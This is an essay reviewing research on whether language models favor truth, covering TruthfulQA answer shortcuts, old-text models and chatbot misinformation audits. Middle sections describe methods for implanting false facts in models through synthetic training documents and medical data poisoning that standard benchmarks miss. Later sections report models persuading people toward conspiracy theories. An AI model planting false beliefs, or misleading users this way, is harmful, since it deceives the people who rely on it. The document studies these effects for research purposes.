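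Research papers still use older models and formats, which makes their scores hard to compare. *DHI* (2026), for example, lists an average of 30.9 for a base model with 7 billion parameters and 42.2 for a chat model with 70 billion. The models differ in both size and chat training, so the gap does not show how much either one contributes. The *TruthfulQA-MC* entry in AIMS, a Stanford database, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, but it bases this on 150 models from the first version of a public leaderboard.

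### Guessing the answer without the question

A model can also do well on multiple-choice questions by using patterns in the choices. In the original version, several wrong choices were often paraphrases of one another, so the choice that differed from the rest was likely to be correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question.

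Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has two choices, one true and one false, and recommended using it from then on. They doubt that models relied much on the old shortcut, because nearly all models did better with two choices than with more. This is weak evidence, since random guessing is right half the time with two choices and less than a quarter of the time in the old version. The very high correlation between the models' scores on the two versions is stronger evidence.

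The new version has a shortcut too. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations and hedges. It was not given the questions but was right 68.9% of the time. Negations were the most useful feature. According to a web page about the work, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, because the right response to a false assumption is often "no". According to the same page, the classifier scored higher than 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard in September 2026, although those models were given the questions.

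Namjoo and colleagues also cite a study in which a small language model learned to pick the true answer 83% of the time without seeing the question. The model may have relied partly on real knowledge, which the six-feature classifier did not have. For example, a reader who knows the facts can recognize "Watermelon seeds are poisonous" as false without seeing a question.

Nothing obvious would make a base model that has never seen the answer key favor answers that begin with "no". Post-training could, because developers often reward assistants for correcting false assumptions and admitting uncertainty. Some of chat models' advantage might therefore come from their style of answering. To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most helped the classifier, leaving 476 of 790. On these, the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. The ranking of 14 open models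 stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.915), so differences between models on TruthfulQA probably don't depend mainly on these six features.

### Newer tests of misconceptions

Researchers have also tested popular errors with new questions that are less likely to have leaked into training data, and the results vary by subject. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) used claims from a well-known book on popular psychology, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. Language models accepted fewer of these myths than people did.

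*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite for autism. Across 28 statements, language models gave wrong answers 44.8% of the time and people 36.2% of the time. The models did better than people on myths that scientific writing has widely refuted, such as the idea that screen use causes autism, but worse on subtler myths. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, which may have taught them things that are rare in text.

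These two results are compatible if models do best on misconceptions that many people have refuted in writing. The psychology myths came from a book that debunks them, so at least one detailed refutation of each already existed. A misconception that few people have refuted may be harder for a model to reject, even if fewer people believe it. On this account, models could be more accurate than the average person on some subjects because those who write about a myth are better informed than those who believe it.

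Results from English may not carry over to other languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends TruthfulQA beyond English, reports that models handle questions about universal knowledge more consistently across languages than questions that depend on a place or time. It also finds that a language model's judgments of written answers match human judgments better than multiple-choice scores do, which is another reason for caution about results based only on those scores.

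### Why selected questions cannot give an overall rate

The 2021 study and the Pythia results show that a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at choosing the truth on the same questions. This refutes the strongest form of the truth-favoring claim, that better prediction always makes a model more truthful. The later results also rule out the opposite claim, that better prediction always makes a model less truthful, since Gopher and Chinchilla, also base models, improved on these questions.

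TruthfulQA cannot show how often prediction favors the truth overall, because Lin and colleagues chose questions that people get wrong. Suppose 300 out of 10,000 factual questions involve a popular misconception. A small model answers 30% of those 300 correctly, and 30% of the rest. A larger model answers only 20% of the 300 correctly, but 90% of the rest. Accuracy would then fall from 30% to 20% on a test of only the 300 questions, while rising from 30% to about 88% on all 10,000.

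The control questions in the 2021 study illustrate this, because the same models improved with size once a few words had changed. A model that becomes better at giving the most common answer would do worse on the original questions and better on the controls. McKenzie and colleagues similarly note that the choice of test can easily create inverse scaling. A set of simple true-or-false questions with the correct labels swapped would almost certainly show it, because models that knew more would score lower. TruthfulQA's labels are correct, but its questions were selected so that the popular answer would be wrong.

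Tests of ordinary knowledge have the reverse problem, since the correct answer is usually also the most common one. A fair estimate would need questions chosen without regard to whether people get them right, and a count of how often the training text supports each answer. The claim that text prediction favors the truth would gain support if base models assigned the true answer a higher probability than its share of the answers in that text, and if the gap grew as the models got better at prediction.

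## Implanting false facts in trained models

Krestnikov's models started from random parameters, so a false rule had no earlier knowledge to contradict. A trained language model has already learned about orbits, elections and recipes from millions of documents. Researchers can train it further on a new falsehood and test whether that knowledge makes the falsehood harder to learn. If contradicting the rest of the corpus puts a falsehood at a disadvantage, false facts that conflict with a great deal of it should be harder to teach than those that conflict with little.

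The comparison is somewhat biased against the truth, because the extra training repeats the falsehood thousands of times and hardly ever states the true version, whereas the web contains both. These experiments therefore test how well a model's existing knowledge withstands contrary training. They don't show which version a model would favor if it learned both at once.

### Twenty-four false facts

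*Believe It or Not* describes the most thorough experiment of this kind. Slocum, Minder and colleagues chose 24 false facts and, for each one, prepared a few paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that fitted each description. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to predict these documents, usually implanting one fact at a time.

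| Kind of false fact | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has learned |
| Event before the training text ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
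| Blatant error | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The Kansas and gravity examples differ greatly in how much else would have to change. A different result in Kansas would change some news reports and state laws, but not astronomy. Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the gravitational force by four under the real inverse square law, but would divide it by eight under an inverse cube law. If we adjusted the sun's pull so that the Earth still took a year to go around it, Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far away, would take 5.2² or about 27 years instead of 12.

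The descriptions can also explain away such conflicts. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the length of the year would change under the false law or whether something would preserve it. A conspiracy theory's stock excuse explains away conflicts in the same way.

### Using a false fact

The researchers define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact as true.

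One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fact affects the budget only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one.

Implanted facts often affected such answers, although blatant falsehoods did so less in practical tasks. Even the inverse cube law changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the training documents were in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

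### Defending a false fact

Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but after training, the model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The model repeated this when told that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Asked to find the error in a passage containing the false result, it made a muddled point about the resulting abortion ban and again answered that the amendment had passed. In a debate with another model, it attributed the result to high rural turnout that outweighed opposition in places such as Camden County. Kansas has no Camden County. The model repeated the name from the implanted description without checking it against its other information about Kansas.

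Implanting the inverse cube law worked much less well. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. More generally, when the researchers showed models descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was more likely, the models seldom chose the false one when the implanted fact was blatantly wrong.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. The gravity example fits this view, because the model's original knowledge of physics survived the training but affected the answer only when the question raised the possibility of an error. This is a difficulty for the assertion version of the truth-favoring claim, since people asking ordinary questions seldom warn that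 the answer may be wrong.

More reasoning did little to correct the false facts. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. It switched between the false claim and the true one in no more than about 10% of its answers. These switches were usually toward the truth for blatant errors but toward the falsehood for more plausible ones.

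Across several model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted implanted facts at least as readily as smaller ones. If more knowledge always gave more protection, larger models would have adopted them less readily. But larger models also learn more from the same amount of new text, which could hide any extra resistance.

### Representing a false fact

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most implanted facts passed, except the most blatant falsehoods. False facts that the researchers merely asserted in a persuasive prompt also did well, even though the model readily abandoned them when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has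 replaced its earlier knowledge.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted by the same method, plus 20 facts the researchers had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting recent training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the events dated after the model's original training text ended and three of the five earlier events.

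A blatant falsehood usually left a detectable difference, while a plausible one could become indistinguishable from ordinary knowledge, at least to a linear probe. This supports the view that a large body of knowledge resists some falsehoods. But Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted fact. When they broke one probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false claims, conspiracy theories and hypothetical scenarios, as expected if the model represented the implanted facts as doubtful. Others responded to things being normal or conventional. The generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

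### Why some facts resist

The researchers could partly predict which facts would be hard to implant. Before the extra training, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer relative to the true one. This explained about 60% of the variation in most of their later measures. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted the results less well. Less plausible facts also took more documents to implant.

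These results don't show whether a fact is hard to replace because it fits with many others or because it is repeated often. Newton's law of gravity has both properties. The usual baking temperature for cakes appears in many recipes, but little else depends on it. In one example, Qwen3-32B's output mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. We would expect this if connections to other facts protect a fact better than repetition does, but it is only one answer. A proper test would compare facts that are equally common in the training text but differ in how much else depends on them.

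### Consistent documents and credible sources

To find out what makes implanting work, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents. Some contradicted the description of the false world, some supported it only vaguely, and some contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents more consistent and more direct greatly increased how far the model adopted the false facts, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

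Varied documents were about as good as paraphrases of a single description at making the model repeat the false fact when asked directly, but much better at making it use the fact in related tasks. A model may therefore learn to use a falsehood that appears in many kinds of writing, as well as repeat it. Astrology appears in columns, handbooks and dating advice, so it has this advantage too.

The apparent credibility of the source made almost no difference to how well the model adopted the false facts. The researchers compared documents that named respected people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not be the cause.

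This result can be reconciled with the experiments in which models learned to rely more on sources with a good record. In those experiments, some sources agreed with other text better than others did, so distinguishing between them improved prediction. Here every document supported the same story, so ignoring the less impressive authors would not have improved prediction. If reliability in training amounts to agreement with other text, thousands of documents that agree with one another can count as reliable on that basis alone.

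The earlier effect was also small, and it might not appear where a false fact already has overwhelming support. Slocum and colleagues' result suggests that attributing documents to a respected source adds little when the documents tell a consistent story. But the researchers did not attribute the documents to sources with a bad reputation, so the result doesn't show that models learn equally well from a scientific journal and a known conspiracy site.

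Overall, the result supports the objection from coherent falsehoods. The model learned a false fact better when the documents were consistent with each other, and it could learn the fact without a trustworthy source.

### Warnings that the text is false

Slocum and colleagues tested a stronger source cue by starting every training document with a notice that it was false. This weakened the models' belief only in the blatant errors. The models could recognize the documents as false when asked about them, but this hardly affected what they learned from the more plausible ones.

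Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem in a much larger Qwen model. In one example, the training documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, with repeated warnings that the story was false. They report that after training on such documents, the model answered as if the false claims were true 88.6% of the time on average, up from 2.5%. But the model recognized the claims as false when it had the same documents in its prompt.

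One kind of cue did work. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact once the instructions were removed. This fits the role-play experiments, in which a model could learn a character's false beliefs without changing its own answers much. It seems to matter whether the cue tells the model that it is playing a part.

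Original training probably doesn't work in quite the same way. If it did, articles that debunk a myth would teach the myth, and models would do worst on the myths people have refuted most often. The tests of psychology and autism myths suggest the opposite. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter asks whether a novel about Sheeran winning a medal could mislead a model if nobody ever wrote that the medal was fictional. Plenty of other text makes it clear that well-known novels are fiction, but intensive training on one invented story includes no such text.

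Intensive training on one subject also has side effects. Without countermeasures, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained sometimes brought up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves recognizable traces in a model's activations, and that measures to reduce these traces also affect how strongly the model adopts the false fact. An implanted fact may therefore be more prominent than one the model learned from a few pages among billions.

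All of these facts are also fairly isolated, whereas an ideology connects many claims and values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tests something closer to an ideology by training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

### False facts in the prompt

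A false claim in a prompt can also override what a model has learned. Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models what looked like a web search result containing the true account, and the models often gave up the implanted fact. But a search result containing the false account misled the original model about as easily. The models followed whatever the page contained, so the correction is not evidence that they favor the truth.

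Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by the fact it supported, and then tested it on new false facts. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

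On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model also often accepted a false fact, but it usually mentioned the source. In effect, the training taught the model to treat one source as always right, because every document agreed with the fact that came before it.

This trust was weaker than the belief produced by training on a single fact. In one test, the trained model still asserted the false fact after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but the rate at which it did so without mentioning the prompt was at most 20%. It had mostly learned to follow the source while tracking where the claim came from.

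Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's activations into the words most strongly associated with them, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. When the marked part of the prompt contained a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words per position, compared with 0.01 for a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both, so this measure no longer distinguished false facts from true ones, although the model may have represented the falsehood in some other way.

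Implanting a single fact in a model also made it more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. The average rose to 34% in models that each had one implanted fact, although they still recognized real things and most of the famous fiction. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt averaged 12%. So a model's existing knowledge can do little to stop it from accepting unfamiliar falsehoods, even ones unrelated to the fact it has just learned.

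### Misinformation mixed into the training text

In all these experiments, the model had already learned most of what it knew before it was trained on the false documents. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tests the effect of including misinformation in a large training collection that also contains accurate text. Replacing 0.001% of the text with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical errors.

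This small percentage can be misleading because it is a share of all the text, not of the text about a particular subject. In a hypothetical collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If only two million tokens of accurate text discussed a certain medicine, a million false ones would make up a third of the training text about it. Medical coverage is also uneven. According to the study's supplementary information, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common in the study's collection, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

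The result shows that a large amount of accurate text on other subjects, including other areas of medicine, does not reliably protect a model from learning a false claim. A false claim about a drug's effects may conflict with very little outside the few documents that discuss the drug. The result therefore does not mean that one false statement can outweigh 100,000 true ones on the same question.

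Ordinary tests can miss the damage because a model can learn a few dangerous errors while still answering most questions correctly. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models performed as well as uncorrupted ones on standard medical benchmarks. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* proposes checking a model's answers against a fixed database of medical relationships. This safeguard relies on labeled facts, which text prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

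## What released models say: models trained on old texts and today's chatbots

Old books contain false claims that nobody planted, unlike the experiments on implanted facts, in which researchers picked the false claims and had a language model write the documents. Nineteenth-century physicists wrote at length about the luminiferous aether, and in 1930 most English-speaking geologists still rejected the idea that continents move. If a model is trained only on text from before a given year, its training data contain the errors of that period and few of the later corrections. Its answers could therefore show what prediction does when most of the training text agrees on something false. Several groups have built such models, but there is little systematic evidence yet on how they handle mistaken science.

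### Models with an early cutoff

| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation, so differences between the two should come mostly from their training text.

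*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained almost entirely on books from Harvard Library's collections. Ranke-4B is a family of models from a team of economic historians. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that such models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of their period more reliably than a modern model with a suitable prompt, but they give no test results.

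### Missing knowledge and false theories

A model with an early cutoff can get a scientific question wrong because its sources were wrong or because it never learned what they said. From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, when it is actually 46. If a model trained on text from before 1931 keeps answering 48, it is reproducing its sources' error, and the answer is an imitative falsehood. If it answers 30 one time and 52 the next, it never learned what the textbooks taught, so those answers are not imitative falsehoods.

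Missing knowledge explains much of what these models get wrong. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and another accurate detail. On events from before each model's cutoff, the best version of TypewriterLM was right 6.2% of the time and the best version of Talkie 34.5%. These events had already happened when the training text was written, so false theories probably don't explain most of the failures.

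Levine and colleagues found that Talkie does worse than its web-trained twin on tests of knowledge, and that removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves the gap. They suspect the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from badly scanned pages. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

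Unfamiliar wording also causes errors. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A low score on a modern science test, such as TypewriterLM's 43% on easy grade-school questions, may therefore partly reflect the questions' style.

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge usually answers anyway, in the language of its sources. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that explained "the internet" in the bureaucratic terms of the Qing dynasty, as something to do with manufacturing quotas. The answer sounds like the period, but no one then believed it, so it would be a mistake to read it as a false theory the model had learned.

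### Documented answers

The published answers that come closest to reproducing period beliefs are forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked about a second world war, predicted there would not be one because the madness of 1914–1918 had passed. Its answer also included a warning about smoldering animosities in Europe, with Italy and Yugoslavia as a possible flashpoint. That is a reasonable summary of what people were writing around 1930, but a forecast doesn't show how the model handles an established theory that was wrong.

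Asked about the world in 2026, Talkie described steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. By 1929, the fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in less than five days. The model seems to have continued a much older kind of text. Missing knowledge is not a good explanation, because Talkie's training text must have covered these faster crossings.

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen found the same tendency more systematically by asking Talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. In one reply, the president was Buchanan and his expected successor was Lincoln. Each of these claims helps predict the other, and both fit late 1860, but they are 70 years out of date for a model trained on text up to 1930.

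A corpus that covers more than a century contains many sets of beliefs, and the model has to infer from the prompt which to use. Breen could move Talkie's poetry toward the 1920s or the eighteenth century by changing the wording of the request. If Talkie invoked the aether to answer a physics question, we would need to know whether it had treated the question as coming from 1860 or 1930, because nearly all physicists accepted the aether in 1860 and most had abandoned it by 1930.

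Period prejudice is easier to document. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents much smaller models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and warns that they reproduce antisemitic statements. Levine and colleagues give a similar, more general warning about Talkie. Such statements mix value judgments with false factual claims. Neither warning includes a count of how often the models assert the false claims.

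### Scoring fit to the period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful evaluation so far. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. It measures whether an answer suits the date and the speaker, not whether it is true, so an answer that repeats an error of the time could score higher than the modern correction.

For questions of knowledge and inference, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the period's answer and to distractors. Talkie's base model preferred the period's answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its web-trained counterpart. So the training text changes which answers are likely, as we would expect of any good predictor. The category mixes facts that have not changed since 1900 with textbook problems and questions that nobody could answer at the time, so the ten-point difference is weak evidence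 about mistaken science in particular.

People of the period gave different answers to other questions, such as how much the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay mattered to Western education in India. A colonial commission wrote in 1882 that his advocacy was decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay's memorandum. Underwood and colleagues therefore tell the model whose answer they want.

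Modern models can also do this, so learning the later corrections evidently does not erase the older beliefs. When the models wrote their own answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the knowledge questions and Talkie's chat version scored 22.6%. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date more closely, though it still overdid the period manner, for instance with too many thees and thous in dialogue.

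A better test of the truth-favoring claim would use questions whose true answer was a minority view. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and by 1930 both supporters and opponents had published a good deal. Researchers could count how often each view appears in Talkie's training text, then use neutrally worded prompts to measure the probability the base model assigns to each. If 15% of the relevant passages defended drift and the model gave it 40%, that would be strong evidence that a claim's fit with other facts, such as matching coastlines and fossils, counts for more than repetition. A result near 15% would suggest that the model simply reproduces how often each view appears. Researchers could use Ranke-4B's series of cutoffs to make the same comparison before and after a correction became common.

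### Reaching later discoveries

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a more ambitious test when he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a version in which researchers remove the theory from the training text, supply the observations available at the time along with consistency requirements, and check whether the system invents similar principles. The paper lists a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt.

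Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so the old texts contain at least one clue that something was wrong. If a model trained on them worked out a better theory, that would strongly support Kelly's picture of truth as an attractor. Failure would show less, because a model may be too weak to work out a theory even if its training favors true ones.

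The announcements of Talkie, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B report no such discovery. The nearest result is in programming. Levine and colleagues gave a few examples of Python code to models trained on pre-1931 text and asked them to write new functions. The few correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of inverse operations, but it is very far from replacing an accepted theory.

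Any success would also raise the suspicion that the answer had leaked into the training text, since a few pages on relativity might be enough to spoil the test. Talkie has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this answer to an annual series on mineral resources. The later volumes had passed the filter because the series began in 1882. Modern transcription software can also insert modern facts when transcribing an old page.

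### Audits of today's chatbots

Today's chatbots have the opposite problem as evidence, because their training text includes the corrections along with the errors, and their developers have trained them to prefer the corrections.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits how chatbots handle false claims circulating in the news. In August 2025 it tested ten leading chatbots on ten such claims. Its staff raised each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of cases, up from 18% a year earlier.

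Part of this increase has the same cause as the decline on TruthfulQA, where larger models gave fewer non-answers. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the 2024 rate was already 18/69, or 26%. So about half of the rise from 18% to 35% comes from chatbots answering more often, and the other half from answers getting worse.

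NewsGuard found large differences between products. Claude repeated the false claim in 10% of cases, Google's Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. NewsGuard gave each product only 30 prompts, so Claude and Gemini differ by two answers, while Claude and Inflection's chatbot differ by 14. All of these companies trained their models on broadly similar web text, so differences this large are more likely to come from post-training and from how each product searches the web than from next-token prediction.

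NewsGuard blames web search for much of the deterioration, because a chatbot that looks up a fresh rumor may find mostly the sites that spread it. But the rate depends heavily on which claims the auditors choose. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested four chatbots on Russian disinformation and found that only 5% of the answers repeated it. The chatbots cited pro-Kremlin sites mainly when answering narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard picks claims that are already spreading and, in a third of its prompts, asks for help spreading them, so its 35% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get false answers.

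Older conspiracy theories have had decades of rebuttals. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), at Queensland University of Technology, asked several chatbots about nine theories, some old and some new, as a casually curious user might. The chatbots tended to push back firmly on theories with racist or antisemitic content. They speculated much more readily about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, often presenting false theories alongside the official account. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did worst in a setting called "Fun Mode".

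The chatbots were firmest in rejecting theories where a false answer would embarrass a company most. If coherence determined the answers, we would expect them to be firmest against the theories that conflict with the most other text. This suggests deliberate safeguards, although the study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

### Assigned personas

The company supplies the Fun Mode persona, and users can assign others. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models personas that differed in traits such as political affiliation, then had them judge news headlines and scientific evidence. Some personas lowered the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret gun control data correctly when the correct conclusion suited the persona's politics.

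The data were the same in both cases, so the models had the skill to read them. This fits the persona hypothesis, since a persona can change the model's answer even when the prompt contains all the information needed.

The stated speaker also matters in the more neutral setting of the *Chronologic* questions. Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, these questions with the wrong descriptions of who was supposed to be answering. Its score fell from 93.1% to 85.9% on knowledge and from 68.0% to 54.3% on writing in the style of the period. The knowledge score fell less, presumably because a French writer and an American one would name the same capital of France.

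### Chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories

The audits measure how often chatbots fail, but chatbots can also make the correct case in great detail. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk participants out of their belief over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

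Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations also slightly weakened belief in theories that nobody had mentioned. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, talking with the model did not reduce their belief in it.

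This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo had learned the true account of many events along with the false ones. Believers raise particular details, such as the temperature at which steel weakens or the path of a bullet, and simply saying that the theory is false would not have answered them. In later experiments, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without facts and evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report that the effect remained when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so trust in machines does not explain it.

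But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief when it argued for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one, and the standard version had very similar effects.

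When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less able to persuade people of conspiracy theories. Arguing for a false theory requires false supporting claims, and GPT-4o could apparently recognize many of them when told to leave them out. This supports the representation version of the truth-favoring claim, but not the probability version, since the model readily produced the false claims without that instruction.

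### How post-training changes the evidence

A chatbot's answer depends on its base model, its post-training, the instructions the company adds to each conversation and any pages it has looked up, but outsiders see only the final answer. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI, somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Such a change does not affect how well the model predicts text.

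Talkie's developers released both a base model and a chat version, so comparing the two shows how large such effects can be in a historical model. They built the chat version using etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books, then improved it with ratings from Claude. The table compares the two versions on the tests by Luo and colleagues and by Underwood and colleagues.

| Test | Talkie, base model | Talkie, chat version |
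|---|---|---|
| Written answers about events before 1931, strictly marked | 2.9% | 34.5% |
| Period knowledge, by the probability of the listed answers | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| Period knowledge, in written answers | 20.3% | 22.6% |

Talkie's base and chat versions learned from the same 260 billion tokens. Post-training made the model twelve times as likely to answer correctly about historical events, probably because the base model often doesn't respond to a question by answering it. On the questions about period knowledge, post-training almost halved the accuracy of the model's probabilities and hardly changed its written answers. Someone with only the chat version could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate what the model had learned from prediction alone, depending on the test.

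Companies could run the same comparison on their own chatbots by asking the base model and the finished product the same questions about conspiracy theories, with web search off and no company instructions.
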